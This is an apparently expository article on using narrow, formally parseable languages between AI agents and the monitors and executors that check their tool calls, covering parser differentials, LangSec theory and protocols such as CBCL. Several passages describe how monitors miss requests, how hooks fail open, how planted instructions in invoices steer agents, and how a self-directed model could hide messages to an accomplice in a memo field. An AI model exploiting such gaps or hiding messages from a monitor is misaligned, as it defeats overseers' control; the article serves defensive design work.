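# Narrow, formally parseable channels between AI agents and the monitors that check them

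## What passes between an AI agent, its monitor and the program that acts

An AI agent is a language model that acts through other programs, in repeated steps. To pay a bill or delete a file, the model writes a request, which is a message asking for the action, and ordinary software carries it out. The most common kind of request is a tool call, in which the model names a function that a developer has made available and supplies values for its inputs.

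Agents make mistakes, and people can mislead them, so developers often put a monitor between an agent's request and the action. The monitor may be a set of rules, a classifier, a second language model or a person. Its decision, called the verdict, goes to a guard, a simple program with no learned components that passes or blocks the request. The guard sends the requests it passes to the executor, the program that carries them out.

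This protects people only if the monitor and the executor interpret each message the same way. Otherwise the executor does something the monitor didn't approve. Security researchers encountered this problem long before AI agents existed. One school, language-theoretic security (LangSec), treats every input as a formal language that a program should recognise in full before acting on any of it. Von Hippel and Miyazono place tool calls squarely within this field in *AI Security is a LangSec Problem*. Tool calls are also common. At Maitai, a company that hosts and routes language models, about a third of customers' requests involved them.

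One proposal is to let agents and monitors communicate only through narrow, formally parseable channels. A channel is formally parseable if fixed rules give every valid message one agreed reading, and narrow if it has few valid messages.

### From the model's text to a payment

Suppose an office agent has access to a company's accounts. Forty invoices are open, and the agent asks to pay one, invoice 4417, for 250.00 EUR. *How tool use works*, Anthropic's guide for developers building on Claude, describes the basic exchange. The model emits a structured request, other code runs it, and the result returns to the conversation, where the model chooses its next step. With a monitor in place, the request or something derived from it is read at least six times along the way.

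| Reader | What it receives | What it takes from it |
|---|---|---|
| Serving software | The model's raw text | A tool name and a block of arguments |
| Application | The block of arguments | Invoice 4417, amount 250.00, currency EUR |
| Monitor | The request, often with some context | A judgement: allow or refuse |
| Guard | The verdict | Pass or stop |
| Executor | The approved request | A payment order |
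| Log | A copy of the request, or a few of its fields | A record of what happened |

A language model produces only text, so the serving software must find the tool call in it. The software uses a parser, a program that checks a string against rules and builds the structure the string represents. vLLM, an open-source program for running models, has different parsers for different families of models, because some models write their calls in JSON (a common notation for labelled data), others as Python lists and others between tags. vLLM's *Tool Calling* explains that when the model can choose whether to call a tool and the developer has not turned on strict checking, the software extracts calls from the raw text, and their arguments are occasionally malformed.

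The losses at this step can be large. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes how a contributor ran Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, through a benchmark of tool calls. The model produced about 1,300 successful calls on Moonshot's own servers but only 218 on vLLM. Most of the trouble came from the prompt, where vLLM left out the marker that opens the model's turn, so the model often continued in plain text without calling a tool. The parser also discarded valid calls. It expected identifiers of the form `functions.search:2`, split them at the full stop, and failed when the model wrote `search:2`. Fixes raised the count to roughly 1,000.

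An altered tool call can be harder to notice than a lost one, which may leave a visible gap, because it can look normal. NVIDIA's *Tool Calling Probe Snapshot for Dynamo 1.2* (2026), a record of tests on NVIDIA's software for serving models, includes a case in which Google's Gemma 4 returned a proper tool call, but the database query inside it broke off just before text that resembled a format marker. How much this matters depends on whether the monitor reads the model's output before or after parsing. A monitor placed after the parser checks the same shortened query that the executor runs, although it differs from the one the model wrote. If the monitor reads the raw text instead, it approves the full query, and the executor runs the shortened one unchecked.

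The application then reads the arguments. In the format that OpenAI's *Function calling* describes, they arrive as JSON-encoded text inside a larger message, and the developer's code has to decode that text before it can use a value such as an invoice number.

A monitor often sees only part of an agent's activity. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a monitor for Claude Code, the company's programming agent. This monitor is a language model that reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's own prose or the results of earlier calls. The system allows file reads, and edits inside the project folder, without consulting the monitor. Monitors can be much simpler. Anthropic gives developers a sample script of a few lines that extracts the command from a JSON request and searches it for one dangerous string. If the command passes, the shell (the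 program that runs typed commands) reads the same text by its own, far longer set of rules.

Network equipment may also interpret requests separately from the server that acts on them. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard. Under its *Streamable HTTP* rules, the sender copies selected fields from the body of a request into its headers, so that gateways and logging tools can inspect the request without parsing the body. A gateway could then read `pay_invoice` in the header while the payment server reads something else in the body. To prevent this, a server that processes the body must reject any request whose headers do not match it. The protocol's stated rationale is that components might otherwise "rely on different sources of truth".

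### The request in three forms, and a grammar for it

The agent could ask for the payment in free prose, as a shell command, or as a typed object, in which every value has a name and a type:

```
Please settle 4417 today, the full 250 euros.

pay --invoice 4417 --amount 250.00 --currency EUR

{"tool": "pay_invoice", "invoice": 4417, "amount": "250.00", "currency": "EUR"}
```

A person in the accounts department would understand the first version, but a program could misread it. "Today" might be an instruction about the date or just a way of talking, and "the full 250" might mean the whole invoice or an instalment. Developers sometimes write a search pattern to extract the decision from the model's prose. Anthropic advises that any decision recovered this way should have been a tool call.

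This particular shell command is exact, but the shell interprets it by the rules of a whole programming language. Before the `pay` program receives anything, the shell splits the line into words, replaces variables with their values and acts on symbols that join several commands together. A monitor has to reproduce all of these steps to determine what the line will do. The typed object needs less interpretation because each value is already labeled.

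A grammar is a finite set of rules that fixes which strings are valid messages. Three rules are enough for a small payment language:

```
request  →  "PAY " invoice " " amount " EUR"
invoice  →  one digit from 1 to 9, then three digits from 0 to 9
amount   →  one digit from 1 to 9, then up to three more digits,
            a point, and two digits
```

Given `PAY 4417 250.00 EUR`, a parser matches `PAY` and a space, reads four digits as the invoice number, matches another space, reads `250.00` as the amount, matches a space and `EUR`, and checks that nothing is left over. It then outputs a structure with two parts, invoice 4417 and amount 250.00. It rejects `PAY 4417 250 EUR`, which lacks the cents, and `PAY 4417 250.00 EUR today`, which has an extra word. JSON needs a longer grammar, and developers usually add a schema, which lists the fields a message must have and the type of each, but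 the principle is the same.

The software that runs a model can also enforce a grammar as the model writes, a technique called constrained decoding. At each step, the software blocks any token (a word or piece of a word) that would break the grammar. OpenAI offers this for tools that would otherwise accept any text.

The grammar constrains only a message's form. The parser will accept `PAY 4471 250.00 EUR` even if the agent has swapped two digits. According to vLLM's documentation, constrained decoding guarantees that a call will parse, but the call may still be a poor one.

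### Parseable is one thing, narrow another

The payment grammar is formally parseable but not very narrow. It allows 9,000 invoice numbers and 999,900 amounts, which makes just under nine billion valid messages. The company has only 40 open invoices, and its accounting software already records the amount of each. If the agent only picks an invoice and the software looks up the amount, there are 40 possible messages. OpenAI gives developers similar advice for reasons of reliability, telling them not to make the model fill in values that the program already has. If the user has already clicked on invoice 4417, the request needs no values, so only one message is possible.

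Widening the channel is just as easy. If the payment includes a memo line of 140 characters, each one of 26 letters or a space, the number of valid messages grows by a factor of more than 10^200. Each message still parses in exactly one way, but the parser can't determine what the memo line is for.

A channel can also be narrow without being parseable. Suppose the agent names an invoice by its place in the list, from 001 to 040, so that only 40 messages are possible. Some programming languages treat a leading zero as the sign of a number in base eight. The monitor could therefore read 010 as ten and approve the tenth invoice, while the executor reads it as eight and pays the eighth. Fixed rules for reading numbers would prevent this, but shortening the list would help only if it left fewer than eight entries. Narrowness limits the spare room in a message that could carry information the action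 does not need, which is why researchers who worry about that use measure narrowness in bits.

### Requests, verdicts and refusals

The request goes to the monitor, the verdict goes to the guard, and a refusal goes back to the agent. These messages differ in who writes them and how much information they must contain.

A request has to describe an action, so its size depends on how varied the agent's work is, but a verdict can be tiny. In Anthropic's auto mode, the monitor first answers with a single token, yes or no, and reasons at length only about the actions this answer flags. A program still has to read the verdict. Developers can attach their own checking programs, called hooks, to Claude Code, and these return a verdict as a numeric exit code, with or without JSON. Anthropic warns in its hooks reference that if a hook crashes or prints JSON that Claude Code cannot parse, Claude Code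 lets the action go ahead by default, unless the developer has specified otherwise.

Each refusal gives the agent information that shapes its next request, though refusals get less attention, perhaps because they look harmless. In auto mode, the agent receives a refusal in place of the tool's result, with the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code stops the agent and turns to the user. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that one company's team found at least one refusal in roughly 10% of its session transcripts. Agents also get messages back when a request is merely invalid. If a required value is missing, Claude will correct the call and retry two or three times, according to Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*.

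### Mistakes, outsiders and hostile models

Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action. It may be overeager and go beyond what the user wanted, it may misunderstand what an action will affect, it may follow instructions that someone planted in material it reads, or the model may be pursuing a goal of its own. The first two are honest errors, and grouping them gives three sources of trouble. Von Hippel and Miyazono divide the risks in nearly the same way, into accidental, malicious and "architectural", where "architectural" means a mismatch between the system's goals and the needs of security.

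If an agent makes only honest errors, its designer cannot assume that requests are correct, but can still assume that nobody chose the mistakes deliberately. Failure rates measured on past traffic are therefore a fair guide to the future. The office agent might pay the wrong supplier because two names look alike. In a similar case from Anthropic's incident log, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent chose the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Such a request can be correctly formatted. Anthropic's monitor let through 17% of 52 real overeager actions. In most of the misses that the company examined, the monitor had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. The sample is small, but a stricter grammar would not have prevented those misses.

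Past failure rates no longer bound the risk once an outsider can put text in front of the agent. If a supplier sends an invoice containing a sentence addressed to the agent, someone is choosing the input, and a disagreement between two parsers that ordinary traffic would hit once in a million requests may occur on the first attempt. The designer can still trust the user's own messages and assume that the model is not trying to deceive anyone. Anthropic relies on trust in the user's messages when it keeps tool results away from its monitor, since planted instructions mostly arrive through tool results. As a result, the monitor cannot check whether the agent found an invoice number in the ledger or made it up.

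If the model itself works against its monitor, every request comes from an adversary that sees the reason for each refusal and can try again. The agent's explanations can no longer be treated as evidence, which is one reason Anthropic removes them from what the monitor reads. Agreement between the parsers is no longer enough either, because a payment's memo line that every program in the chain parses the same way could still hold an argument aimed at the monitor or a message to an accomplice. When Anthropic introduced auto mode, it wrote that it did not then see models pursuing their own goals in practice. It had tuned the monitor to catch overeagerness and honest mistakes, the two cases for which it had real examples.

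## Why two programs read one message differently, and what LangSec concludes

A network intrusion detection system watches the traffic entering a site and raises an alarm when it recognises an attack. It receives the same packets as the machines behind it but may reconstruct a different message. In *Network Intrusion Detection* (2001), Handley, Paxson and Kreibich traced such disagreements to three sources.

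Some monitors don't implement part of the protocol. For example, networks may split a packet into fragments, which the receiving machine reassembles. When Ptacek and Newsham tested four commercial monitors in 1998, none reassembled fragments correctly, so a target could receive a complete attack that the monitor had checked only in pieces. More careful programming can fix this.

Even a carefully programmed monitor can misread traffic if it lacks facts about the receiving machine. When fragments overlap and their contents conflict, some operating systems keep whatever arrived first, while others keep the fragment that starts later. Each packet also carries a counter that limits how many network hops it may make, so a packet that passes the monitor can expire before it reaches its destination. To predict what the destination will read, the monitor would need information about the destination's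 operating system and its distance in hops.

Suppose a sender transmits four characters, sending each one twice with different letters: n or r, then i or o, then c or o, then e or t. Depending on which copies arrive and which the receiving machine keeps, it may read "nice", "root" or any of 14 other combinations. A monitor could follow every reading at once, but each additional ambiguous character doubles the number of readings, and 30 such characters produce more than a billion. Handley and colleagues recommend this approach only where the number of readings stays small. They also considered putting a monitor on every machine, which would read exactly what the machine reads but lose the ability to monitor a whole site cheaply, and keeping a database of every machine's behavior, which would require a model of every operating system in use.

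Their remedy was a traffic normaliser, a program that sits in the path of the traffic and rewrites it so that only one reading remains. In the example, it keeps the first letter to arrive in each position, so the monitor and the destination both receive the same meaningless string, "noct". To find what needed rewriting, they went through the packet headers field by field and asked which values two machines might treat differently. They identified 73 rewrites and implemented 54, some of them with no known attack in mind. Their program processed about 100,000 packets a second on an ordinary PC. Because it sits in the path, a normaliser can also drop traffic it has no capacity to check, whereas traffic continues past a passive monitor that can't keep up.

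Rewriting packets can break some network diagnostic tools, which send packets with low hop counters on purpose and fail if a normaliser raises them. Rewriting also can't resolve every ambiguity. The internet's main transport protocol lets a sender mark one character as urgent. If the sender writes "robot" and marks the "b", the receiving application gets either "robot" or "root", depending on one of its own settings. The normaliser has no access to that setting, and either reading may be correct.

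### Two requirements for any message

In *Security Applications of Formal Language Theory* (2011), Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues extended the problem from networks to all software built from communicating parts. They required that each component be able to reject bad input without misbehaving, and that components that exchange messages interpret them the same way.

The first requirement concerns a single program. If it acts on input it hasn't fully checked, it can enter states its programmer never planned for, and whoever chooses the input can steer it from one such state to the next. The input then works as a program, and the software as a computer that runs it. Security researchers call this accidental computer a weird machine. In Farrow's *Interview with Sergey Bratus* (2020), Bratus says that a bridge engineer designs for a known range of wind speeds, but a parser has to behave predictably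 on anything anyone can send. LangSec therefore recommends keeping the message grammar as simple as the job allows, in addition to recognising each message in full. Sassaman and colleagues treat computing power as a privilege, because a format that needs a more powerful parser gives more computing power to an attacker who finds a flaw in it.

The second requirement concerns pairs of programs. Let M be the message a sender intends, E the function that encodes it as bytes, and D the function that decodes those bytes at the other end. Communication has failed whenever

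D(E(M)) ≠ M.

One real case involved website certificates, which are signed statements that a web address belongs to the holder of a particular key. An applicant could ask for a certificate in the name `www.paypal.com`, followed by a zero byte, followed by `.badguy.com`. The issuing authority's software stored the length of each piece of text in front of it, so it treated the zero byte as an ordinary character and the whole name as belonging to badguy.com. Some browsers followed the convention of the C programming language, in which a zero byte ends the text, so they read only `www.paypal.com` and accepted the certificate as valid for that site. Each convention is reasonable on its own, but using both to read the same name caused the failure.

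Adding a monitor to an agent introduces a second decoder. If D₁ is the monitor's decoder and D₂ the executor's, an approval is meaningful only if D₁(b) = D₂(b) for every byte string b that the guard lets through, including strings that no properly working program would write. Internet engineers long followed Jon Postel's maxim that programs should be strict in what they send and liberal in what they accept. Sassaman and colleagues object that liberal programs each repair a malformed message in their own way, which keeps the network running but means they may read the same message differently.

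### Languages, machines and the question of equality

Knowing how complicated two parsers' languages are helps in finding out whether the parsers agree. Noam Chomsky sorted grammars into a hierarchy in the 1950s, and each class corresponds to a kind of machine that can check its strings. A question is decidable if some procedure always finishes with the correct answer. *Seventy Years of Parsing* (Lucas, Anantharaman and Smith, 2026) collects the known results, including the classes for which it is decidable whether two grammars accept the same strings.

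| Class of language | Machine that checks it | Example | Is equality decidable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | Finite automaton, with a fixed set of states and no other memory | The payment messages of the office agent | Yes |
| Deterministic context-free | Automaton with one stack and never a choice of moves | Correctly nested brackets | Yes |
| Context-free | Automaton with one stack and sometimes a choice of moves | Palindromes of even length | No |
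| Context-sensitive | Turing machine with a tape limited by the length of the input | A run of a's, then as many b's, then as many c's | No |
| Recursively enumerable | Turing machine with unlimited tape | Programs that eventually stop | No |

A finite automaton moves to a new state with each character and accepts the text if it ends in an accepting state. It can't check brackets nested to any depth, because it would have to count the open ones with a finite number of states. A machine with a stack can do this by adding a symbol to the stack for each opening bracket and removing the top one for each closing bracket. A Turing machine, the theoretical model of a general-purpose computer, has unlimited tape, and at that level whether a given string is valid may be undecidable.

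Practical formats don't always fit neatly into this hierarchy. Many put a field's length before the field itself, so that `3aaa` is valid and `2aaa` is not. This rule is beyond context-free languages if the length can be arbitrarily large. Real length fields have a maximum, which makes the set of valid messages finite and therefore, strictly speaking, regular. But Lucas and colleagues point out that a lookup table for such a format could have more entries than the universe has atoms. They also describe a newer class, the calc-regular languages, which includes length fields and can still be parsed in time proportional to the message's length. The hierarchy is therefore a rough guide to how hard a format is to reason about, since a format can fall outside the two classes with a "yes" and still be easy to parse.

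For regular languages, the equality test is simple enough to do by hand. Suppose two programmers each write a checker for whole-number amounts, which consist of one or more digits with no leading zero. The first checker has three states, *start*, *valid* and *refused*. The second has four because its programmer distinguishes one digit from several. The test runs the two checkers side by side and lists every pair of states they can reach together.

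| First checker | Second checker | Next pair after a 0 | Next pair after 1 to 9 | If the text ends here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | start | refused, refused | valid, one digit | Both reject |
| valid | one digit | valid, several digits | valid, several digits | Both accept |
| valid | several digits | No change | No change | Both accept |
| refused | refused | No change | No change | Both reject |

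Of the 12 conceivable pairs, only four ever occur, and the checkers agree in all four. This proves they agree on every string of digits, however long, which no amount of testing could establish. Suppose the second programmer forgot the rule about zeros. A 0 at the start then leads to the pair *refused* and *one digit*, where the first checker rejects and the second accepts. The path to that pair gives the shortest text on which they disagree, a single 0.

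This method can fail for parsers with a stack, because a stack can grow without limit and the list of pairs may never end. Nobody had proved whether equality was decidable for deterministic context-free languages until 1997, and Géraud Sénizergues's full proof that it is takes up 166 journal pages. The theorem guarantees that a procedure will finish, but sets no practical limit on how long a developer with two particular parsers would have to wait. Parsing itself takes much less computation. For a deterministic language, the time grows in proportion to the message's length. For context-free languages in general, Lucas and colleagues give a cubic bound, under which a message twice as long could take eight times the work.

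Developers who build monitors often need to know that everything the monitor's parser accepts is also valid for the executor, though the executor may accept more. Sassaman and colleagues note that this question, called containment, is undecidable even for deterministic context-free languages. It becomes decidable in a narrower class, the visibly pushdown languages, where each symbol by itself determines whether the parser adds to its stack, removes from it or leaves it unchanged. If each symbol has the same kind of stack action in both grammars, one can test containment by constructing the language of strings that the first grammar accepts and the second rejects, and checking whether it is empty. JSON belongs to this class once a first pass has split the text into brackets, names and values.

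### Unambiguous grammars need not be deterministic

LangSec's advice is to keep messages within the deterministic context-free languages. It would be convenient if designers could meet this standard just by avoiding ambiguity, that is, by making sure that no valid string has two parse trees. Sassaman and colleagues write that all unambiguous context-free grammars are deterministic. This is a mistake, and three short rules are enough to show it:

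```
S  →  a S a
S  →  b S b
S  →  (nothing)
```

These rules generate the even-length palindromes over the letters a and b. The only way to derive `abba` is to use the first rule for the outer letters, the second for the inner letters, and the third to finish. Every string in the language has exactly one derivation, so the grammar is unambiguous.

A machine that reads from left to right with one stack still needs a choice of moves to check these strings. It has to store the first half and compare it with the second, but it can't detect where the middle is. After `abba`, the text may be complete, or the machine may be halfway through `abbaabba`. If it has already used up its stack to confirm that `abba` is a palindrome, it no longer has the letters needed to check the longer string. Putting a marker in the middle, as in `ab#ba`, makes the language deterministic.

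Few message formats resemble palindromes, and the advice to stay within the deterministic class still holds despite the error. Every deterministic context-free language has an unambiguous grammar, but a designer can't rely on Sénizergues's theorem after showing only that a grammar is unambiguous. Testing for determinism directly is more useful, because software can check whether a grammar belongs to one of the standard deterministic families, while no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary context-free grammar is ambiguous.

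### Monitors that imitate what they protect

Developers often can't change the program they want to protect, so they add a monitor that reproduces how the program interprets its input. Sassaman and colleagues argue that this exchanges one unsolvable problem for another, which they call "hardly an improvement in the long run". If the program's input language is too complex, no procedure can always decide which inputs are valid. The monitor's developer then has to show that the monitor and the program compute the same thing, and for complex languages no procedure can always decide that either. Sassaman and colleagues also argue that a more detailed model of the program can make matters worse, because a more complicated monitor is harder to match to any program.

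The argument goes somewhat further than the mathematics supports. Undecidability means that no single procedure can determine, for every pair of programs, whether the two agree. It doesn't prevent someone from proving that a particular pair agrees, and two copies of the same parser agree trivially. But without a general procedure, each pair needs its own proof, and a new one after every update to either program.

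Some developers of tools that screen database queries have skipped this work. Several modelled SQL, the standard query language, with finite automata, which can't follow nested queries. One research group defended this choice by writing that it had not found the troublesome kind of nesting in practice. Sassaman and colleagues found four instances in the grammar of PostgreSQL, a widely used database. Other developers used a strong enough grammar, but it was for a different dialect of SQL from the one the database used, and they offered no proof that the two matched.

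In 2005, Robert Hansen and Meredith Patterson took another approach with a tool called Dejector. It starts from the database's own grammar and a set of queries known to be good, deletes every rule that those queries don't use, and generates a parser from the remaining rules. Any query that this parser accepts is also valid for the database, because every rule in the smaller grammar is also in the larger one. Whether one grammar accepts everything that another accepts is undecidable in general, but here the answer follows from how the smaller grammar is built. But Dejector depends on one exact version of the database's parser and needs rebuilding whenever that parser changes.

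Anyone who monitors an agent's shell commands has the same choice. They can give the monitor its own imitation of the shell's rules, which Sassaman and colleagues warn against, or they can follow Dejector's approach and limit commands to a small subset of the language the executor already accepts.

### The same text with different meanings

Two parsers can accept exactly the same strings and still interpret them differently. For example, `8-4-2` means (8−4)−2, which is 2, under a grammar that groups subtractions from the left, but 8−(4−2), which is 6, under one that groups them from the right. Both grammars accept the same expressions, so testing whether the two languages are equal would not reveal the difference.

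A stricter test checks whether two grammars accept the same strings with the same parse trees. Ali and Smith point out in *A Survey of Parser Differential Anti-Patterns* (2023) that this is decidable for all context-free grammars, although comparing the strings alone is not. The method puts a pair of brackets around whatever each rule produces, so that the text shows its parse tree. The example becomes `[[8-4]-2]` under the first grammar and `[8-[4-2]]` under the second, leaving out the brackets around single numbers. Grammars bracketed in this way are always deterministic, so the equality test for deterministic languages applies to them.

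Two programs can build the same parse tree from a message and still disagree about what it means. Both may parse the invoice entry `010` as three digits in a row, for example, while one reads it as ten and the other as eight. Ali and Smith report a similar problem in website certificates, which identify the type of each field by a numeric code. Some parsers ignored leading zeros in a code, and others treated them as making a different code. The widely used OpenSSL library did both, since it kept the zeros when it parsed a certificate but dropped them when it printed the result. Any program that worked from the printed version could therefore confuse two codes that OpenSSL had kept separate.

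At GitLab, which hosts software projects, two servers interpreted a whole request differently. The front server checked web requests and rewrote any that used the method PUT, which uploads a file. The server behind it also applied an optional header that replaces a request's stated method with another. A request could arrive marked POST, with a header that changed it to PUT. The front server parsed the header correctly but ignored it and passed the request on unchanged, and the server behind it handled the request as an upload.

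Ali and Smith conclude that parse trees are too narrow a basis for comparison and suggest attribute grammars, which attach a computed value to each part of the tree. A designer can use such a grammar to specify that a string of digits stands for a decimal number. For small languages, an easier solution is to leave out strings that can be interpreted in two ways. The office agent's payment grammar does this by requiring every invoice number to begin with a digit from 1 to 9.

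### What went wrong in real software

LangSec researchers call a disagreement between parsers a parser differential. Ali and Smith collected 18 examples and sorted them by eight underlying causes.

| Cause | Example |
|---|---|
| Programming error | Android's verifier read a length as a negative number, so it checked different bytes from those the phone installed |
| Disagreement about where a field ends | The certificate name with a zero byte in it |
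| One format inside another | Zoom's server and its chat client split a malformed character differently, so the server saw one message and the client two |
| Different standard forms | Of two web servers in a product from F5 Networks, one kept the text after a semicolon in an address and the other removed it |
| Meaning that one program ignores | GitLab's header for changing the method |
| Input with no settled meaning | An Android package contained two files of the same name, and the phone verified one and installed the other |
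| A person who misreads the screen | A file's name looked like part of the warning that displayed it |
| Unclear specification | Email programs disagree about underscores in the part after the @ sign |

Ali and Smith's selection is weak evidence of how common each cause is, because they chose bugs whose origin they could establish from public information, limited the number in each group, and assigned some bugs to more than one cause. In their examples, the message was often invalid and both programs should have refused it, which differs from the usual picture of a differential as two parsers disagreeing about a valid message. Zoom's malformed character broke the rules of the text encoding, and each parser repaired it differently. Strict rejection would have prevented that failure without anyone having to work out which repair was right.

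The F5 case shows how normalising can go wrong. Handley's normaliser passes on the text it has rewritten, so the monitor and the destination start from the same version. In F5's product, each server converted the address to a standard form by its own rules, and the second conversion left the servers with different versions. A canonical form, the single permitted way of writing a message, works only if every later program uses the same one and doesn't rewrite the text again. JSON leaves several rules open, including how to handle a name that appears twice.

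Attackers gave an attachment a name beginning "has been verified", so the program's own warning appeared to confirm that the file was safe. When a person monitors an agent by approving its requests, the approval screen can fail in the same way if it mixes the agent's values into the developer's wording. The screen needs a fixed format too, so that the person can see at a glance where each value begins and ends.

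### Searching for disagreements

Most programs have no written grammar to compare. Ali and Smith describe code in which parsing and checking are scattered among other work, and one parser that just ran a text-search command on its input. In such cases researchers use differential testing, feeding the same input to two or more programs and comparing the results. They don't need a specification of the correct answer, because they are looking only for disagreement between programs. Fuzzing automates the search by generating large numbers of inputs. In 2020 Bratus told Farrow that effective fuzzing for parser differentials did not yet exist, but several research groups have since built tools for it.

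In *PickleFuzzer*, Applegate and Kellas (2026) applied the method to pickle, Python's own format for saving data. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object. The format has no official specification. The standard Python release contains three programs that read it: a loader written in Python, a faster one written in C, and a disassembler that lists the instructions without running them. Applegate and Kellas studied all three and wrote a grammar for valid files.

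The fuzzer uses the grammar to generate a random file, normally with up to 20 instructions, and picks random settings for the loaders. It then gives the file to all three programs in identical environments. It checks whether some programs reported an error while others didn't, and whether the two loaders ended with different data in memory. It ignores differences in speed and in the kind of error.

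In a week, the fuzzer produced more than 42 million files that triggered a disagreement, but these showed only 13 distinct discrepancies, all found within the first six minutes. A 12-hour run with much larger inputs found one more. No discrepancy needed more than five instructions to trigger it. In all but one, at least one program reported an error where another did not.

A researcher who didn't know these results then spent about 60 hours reading the code and also found 14 discrepancies. Ten were the same, so the two searches found 18 in total. Ecologists use overlaps like this to estimate the size of an animal population. If the searches had been independent, the same method would put the total at 14 × 14 / 10, or about 20, leaving two undiscovered. The true number is probably higher, because both searches tend to find the easiest discrepancies. The fuzzer also generates only well-formed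 files, while many of the failures in Ali and Smith's survey began with malformed ones. Applegate and Kellas say the fuzzer can't show that no discrepancies remain.

If a language is narrow enough, a developer can test every valid message instead of a sample. The office agent's simplest channel has 40 valid messages, so a test can run the monitor's parser and the executor's on each one and compare the invoices they return. Testing the full payment grammar, which has just under nine billion messages, would take about two and a half hours at a million messages a second. There are infinitely many strings outside the grammar, but if both parsers are finite automata, the comparison by pairs of states covers those too. A free-text memo line of 140 characters allows too many messages to test them all, so the developer has to rely on proofs about the parsers or on samples.

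## The case for a formal language between agents and their monitors

If the language between two programs is simple enough, developers can prove that both programs accept the same messages. Some researchers conclude that AI agents should act only through such languages.

Von Hippel and Miyazono argue for software checks by elimination. They see three ways to reduce the risks of AI systems: train a model to understand what people want and act for them, have people approve its output, or specify objective properties of the output and check them with software. They doubt that the training will be good enough in time, and they expect human review to break down as AI output becomes more complex. That leaves software checks, which suit tool calls and structured outputs because both features already produce text for programs to read. Structured outputs are answers in a format such as JSON that a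 program can load directly.

Structured outputs are common too. At Maitai, 21.2% of customers' requests involved them, compared with 32.7% for tool calls. The two groups hardly overlapped, so about half of all requests led to text that a parser had to read. These figures come from one company, whose customers may not be typical. Von Hippel and Miyazono also surveyed five founders of startups backed by Y Combinator. Four used structured outputs, only one had built a custom parser, four had security concerns, and none let AI change live systems on its own. They present these answers as anecdotal, and the sample is too small to generalize from.

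They object that developers extend these parsers bit by bit, as customers ask for features, without considering how complex the language has become. The parser usually runs alongside the main application without isolation, so a flaw in it puts everything else at risk. It has to work without assumptions about what a model will write, and when it rejects something, it should return a clear error so that the model can try again.

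One proposal is for tool calls to follow policies that software can enforce, such as never letting a database tool delete data or limiting a weather tool to 100 queries a second. Developers can rule out deletion by giving the agent a query language that has no delete command. A grammar for single messages can't limit the rate, because each query is valid on its own, so the guard also needs a counter.

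Von Hippel and Miyazono propose three lines of research, including stricter type contracts, which would guarantee that an output has the promised fields. Many developers now just ask the model for the right format and convert whatever it returns, which can leave a field without a value. Contracts could also set conditions on values, for example that a payment stays under 1,000 EUR.

More ambitiously, AI systems could prove their own output correct. In 2025, it was described as an open question whether AI could consistently prove anything substantial about software. Such proofs are getting easier to produce. In *A (somewhat) formally verified implementation of Markdown*, Butcher describes writing a partly verified parser for Markdown, a notation for formatting text, as part of a personal project, and credits AI assistance with making this kind of work easy.

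Where policies are too hard to enforce, they suggest sandboxing, for example by letting the agent query a temporary copy of a database. This limits the damage from a bad request even if nobody recognises that the request is bad. Sandboxing wouldn't help the office agent, though, because a payment made in a copy of the accounts never reaches the supplier.

### Agent languages before language models

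Software agents had formal languages decades before language models could call tools. KQML (Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language) dates from the early 1990s. *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (2026) describes KQML's successor, FIPA-ACL, as the first organised effort at a common standard. Both languages drew on speech-act theory, the philosophical study of what people do by speaking, such as asking or promising. Each message therefore has a label for its purpose, such as `tell` or `ask-if`, and separate fields for details such as the receiver and the content.

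A program could easily parse the outer structure of a message in either language, but neither language fixed how to write the content, which could be almost anything. As Hyland-Wood, Ewin and Robinson point out in *CoordX Types* (2026), KQML's designers thought it was too early to settle on one content language. The best-known choices for both languages include first-order logic, where no procedure can decide the validity of every statement.

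FIPA-ACL defined its 22 message types in terms of the sender's beliefs and choices. Munindar Singh objected in 1998 that nobody can verify another agent's mental state. A monitor would have the same difficulty, since it could check that an agent had correctly written a statement of fact but not that the agent believed it.

An early draft of O'Connor's *CBCL* (2025), which describes a newer language, notes that formal agent languages were still rarely deployed and points to their fixed vocabularies as an obstacle. If a warehouse robot says `load-battery` and the charging station understands only `charge`, the exchange stops, and nobody can update every machine at once. Language models can avoid this by writing to each other in prose, which conveys nuances that a formal agent language can't encode, according to *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025). But two readers of the same prose may understand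 it differently. O'Connor wanted a vocabulary that could grow while all agents still understood it the same way.

### How CBCL adds words without adding complexity

*CBCL* (O'Connor, 2026) presents the Common Business Communication Language, which keeps every message, including those that extend the language, within the deterministic context-free languages. The name comes from *The Common Business Communication Language* (1978), in which the computer scientist John McCarthy proposed a shared language for companies' computers.

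CBCL uses S-expressions, a notation from the programming language Lisp that consists of lists in parentheses. A list can contain words, numbers, quoted text and further lists. A simple message gives its type, its recipient and usually some content:

```
(ask @ledger "Is invoice 4417 still open?" :thread t9)
```

The eight core types are `tell`, `ask` and `reply` for exchanging information, `hello` and `bye` for opening and closing a session, `ok` and `error` for reporting success or failure, and `cancel` for calling off an earlier operation. None is a general order to do something. In O'Connor's main example, about tracking a parcel, the request is the content of a `tell`.

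An agent that needs more words defines a dialect, a named set of new message types. Each new type has a template that translates it into the core language. A payment dialect for the office agent might look like this:

```
(meta (define payments (cbcl) @finance
  (:resource-requirements
    ((max-depth 8) (max-expansion-size 512) (verification-time 100)))
  (extend pay-invoice (invoice cents)
    (tell @ledger
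      (payment-order :invoice invoice :cents cents :currency EUR)
      :domain payments))))
```

This definition is itself a CBCL message. One agent can send it to another, which reads it with the parser it already has, checks it and installs it. The office agent can then ask for a payment in one line:

```
(lang payments (pay-invoice 4417 25000))
```

Before installing a dialect, the receiving agent checks it against three rules.

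CBCL bans recursion, so a template can't refer to itself, directly or through other templates. If `pay-twice` expanded into two copies of itself, 20 rounds of expansion would produce about a million messages. CBCL expands each message only once, which would stop this anyway, but the ban lets an agent reject the definition before anyone uses it.

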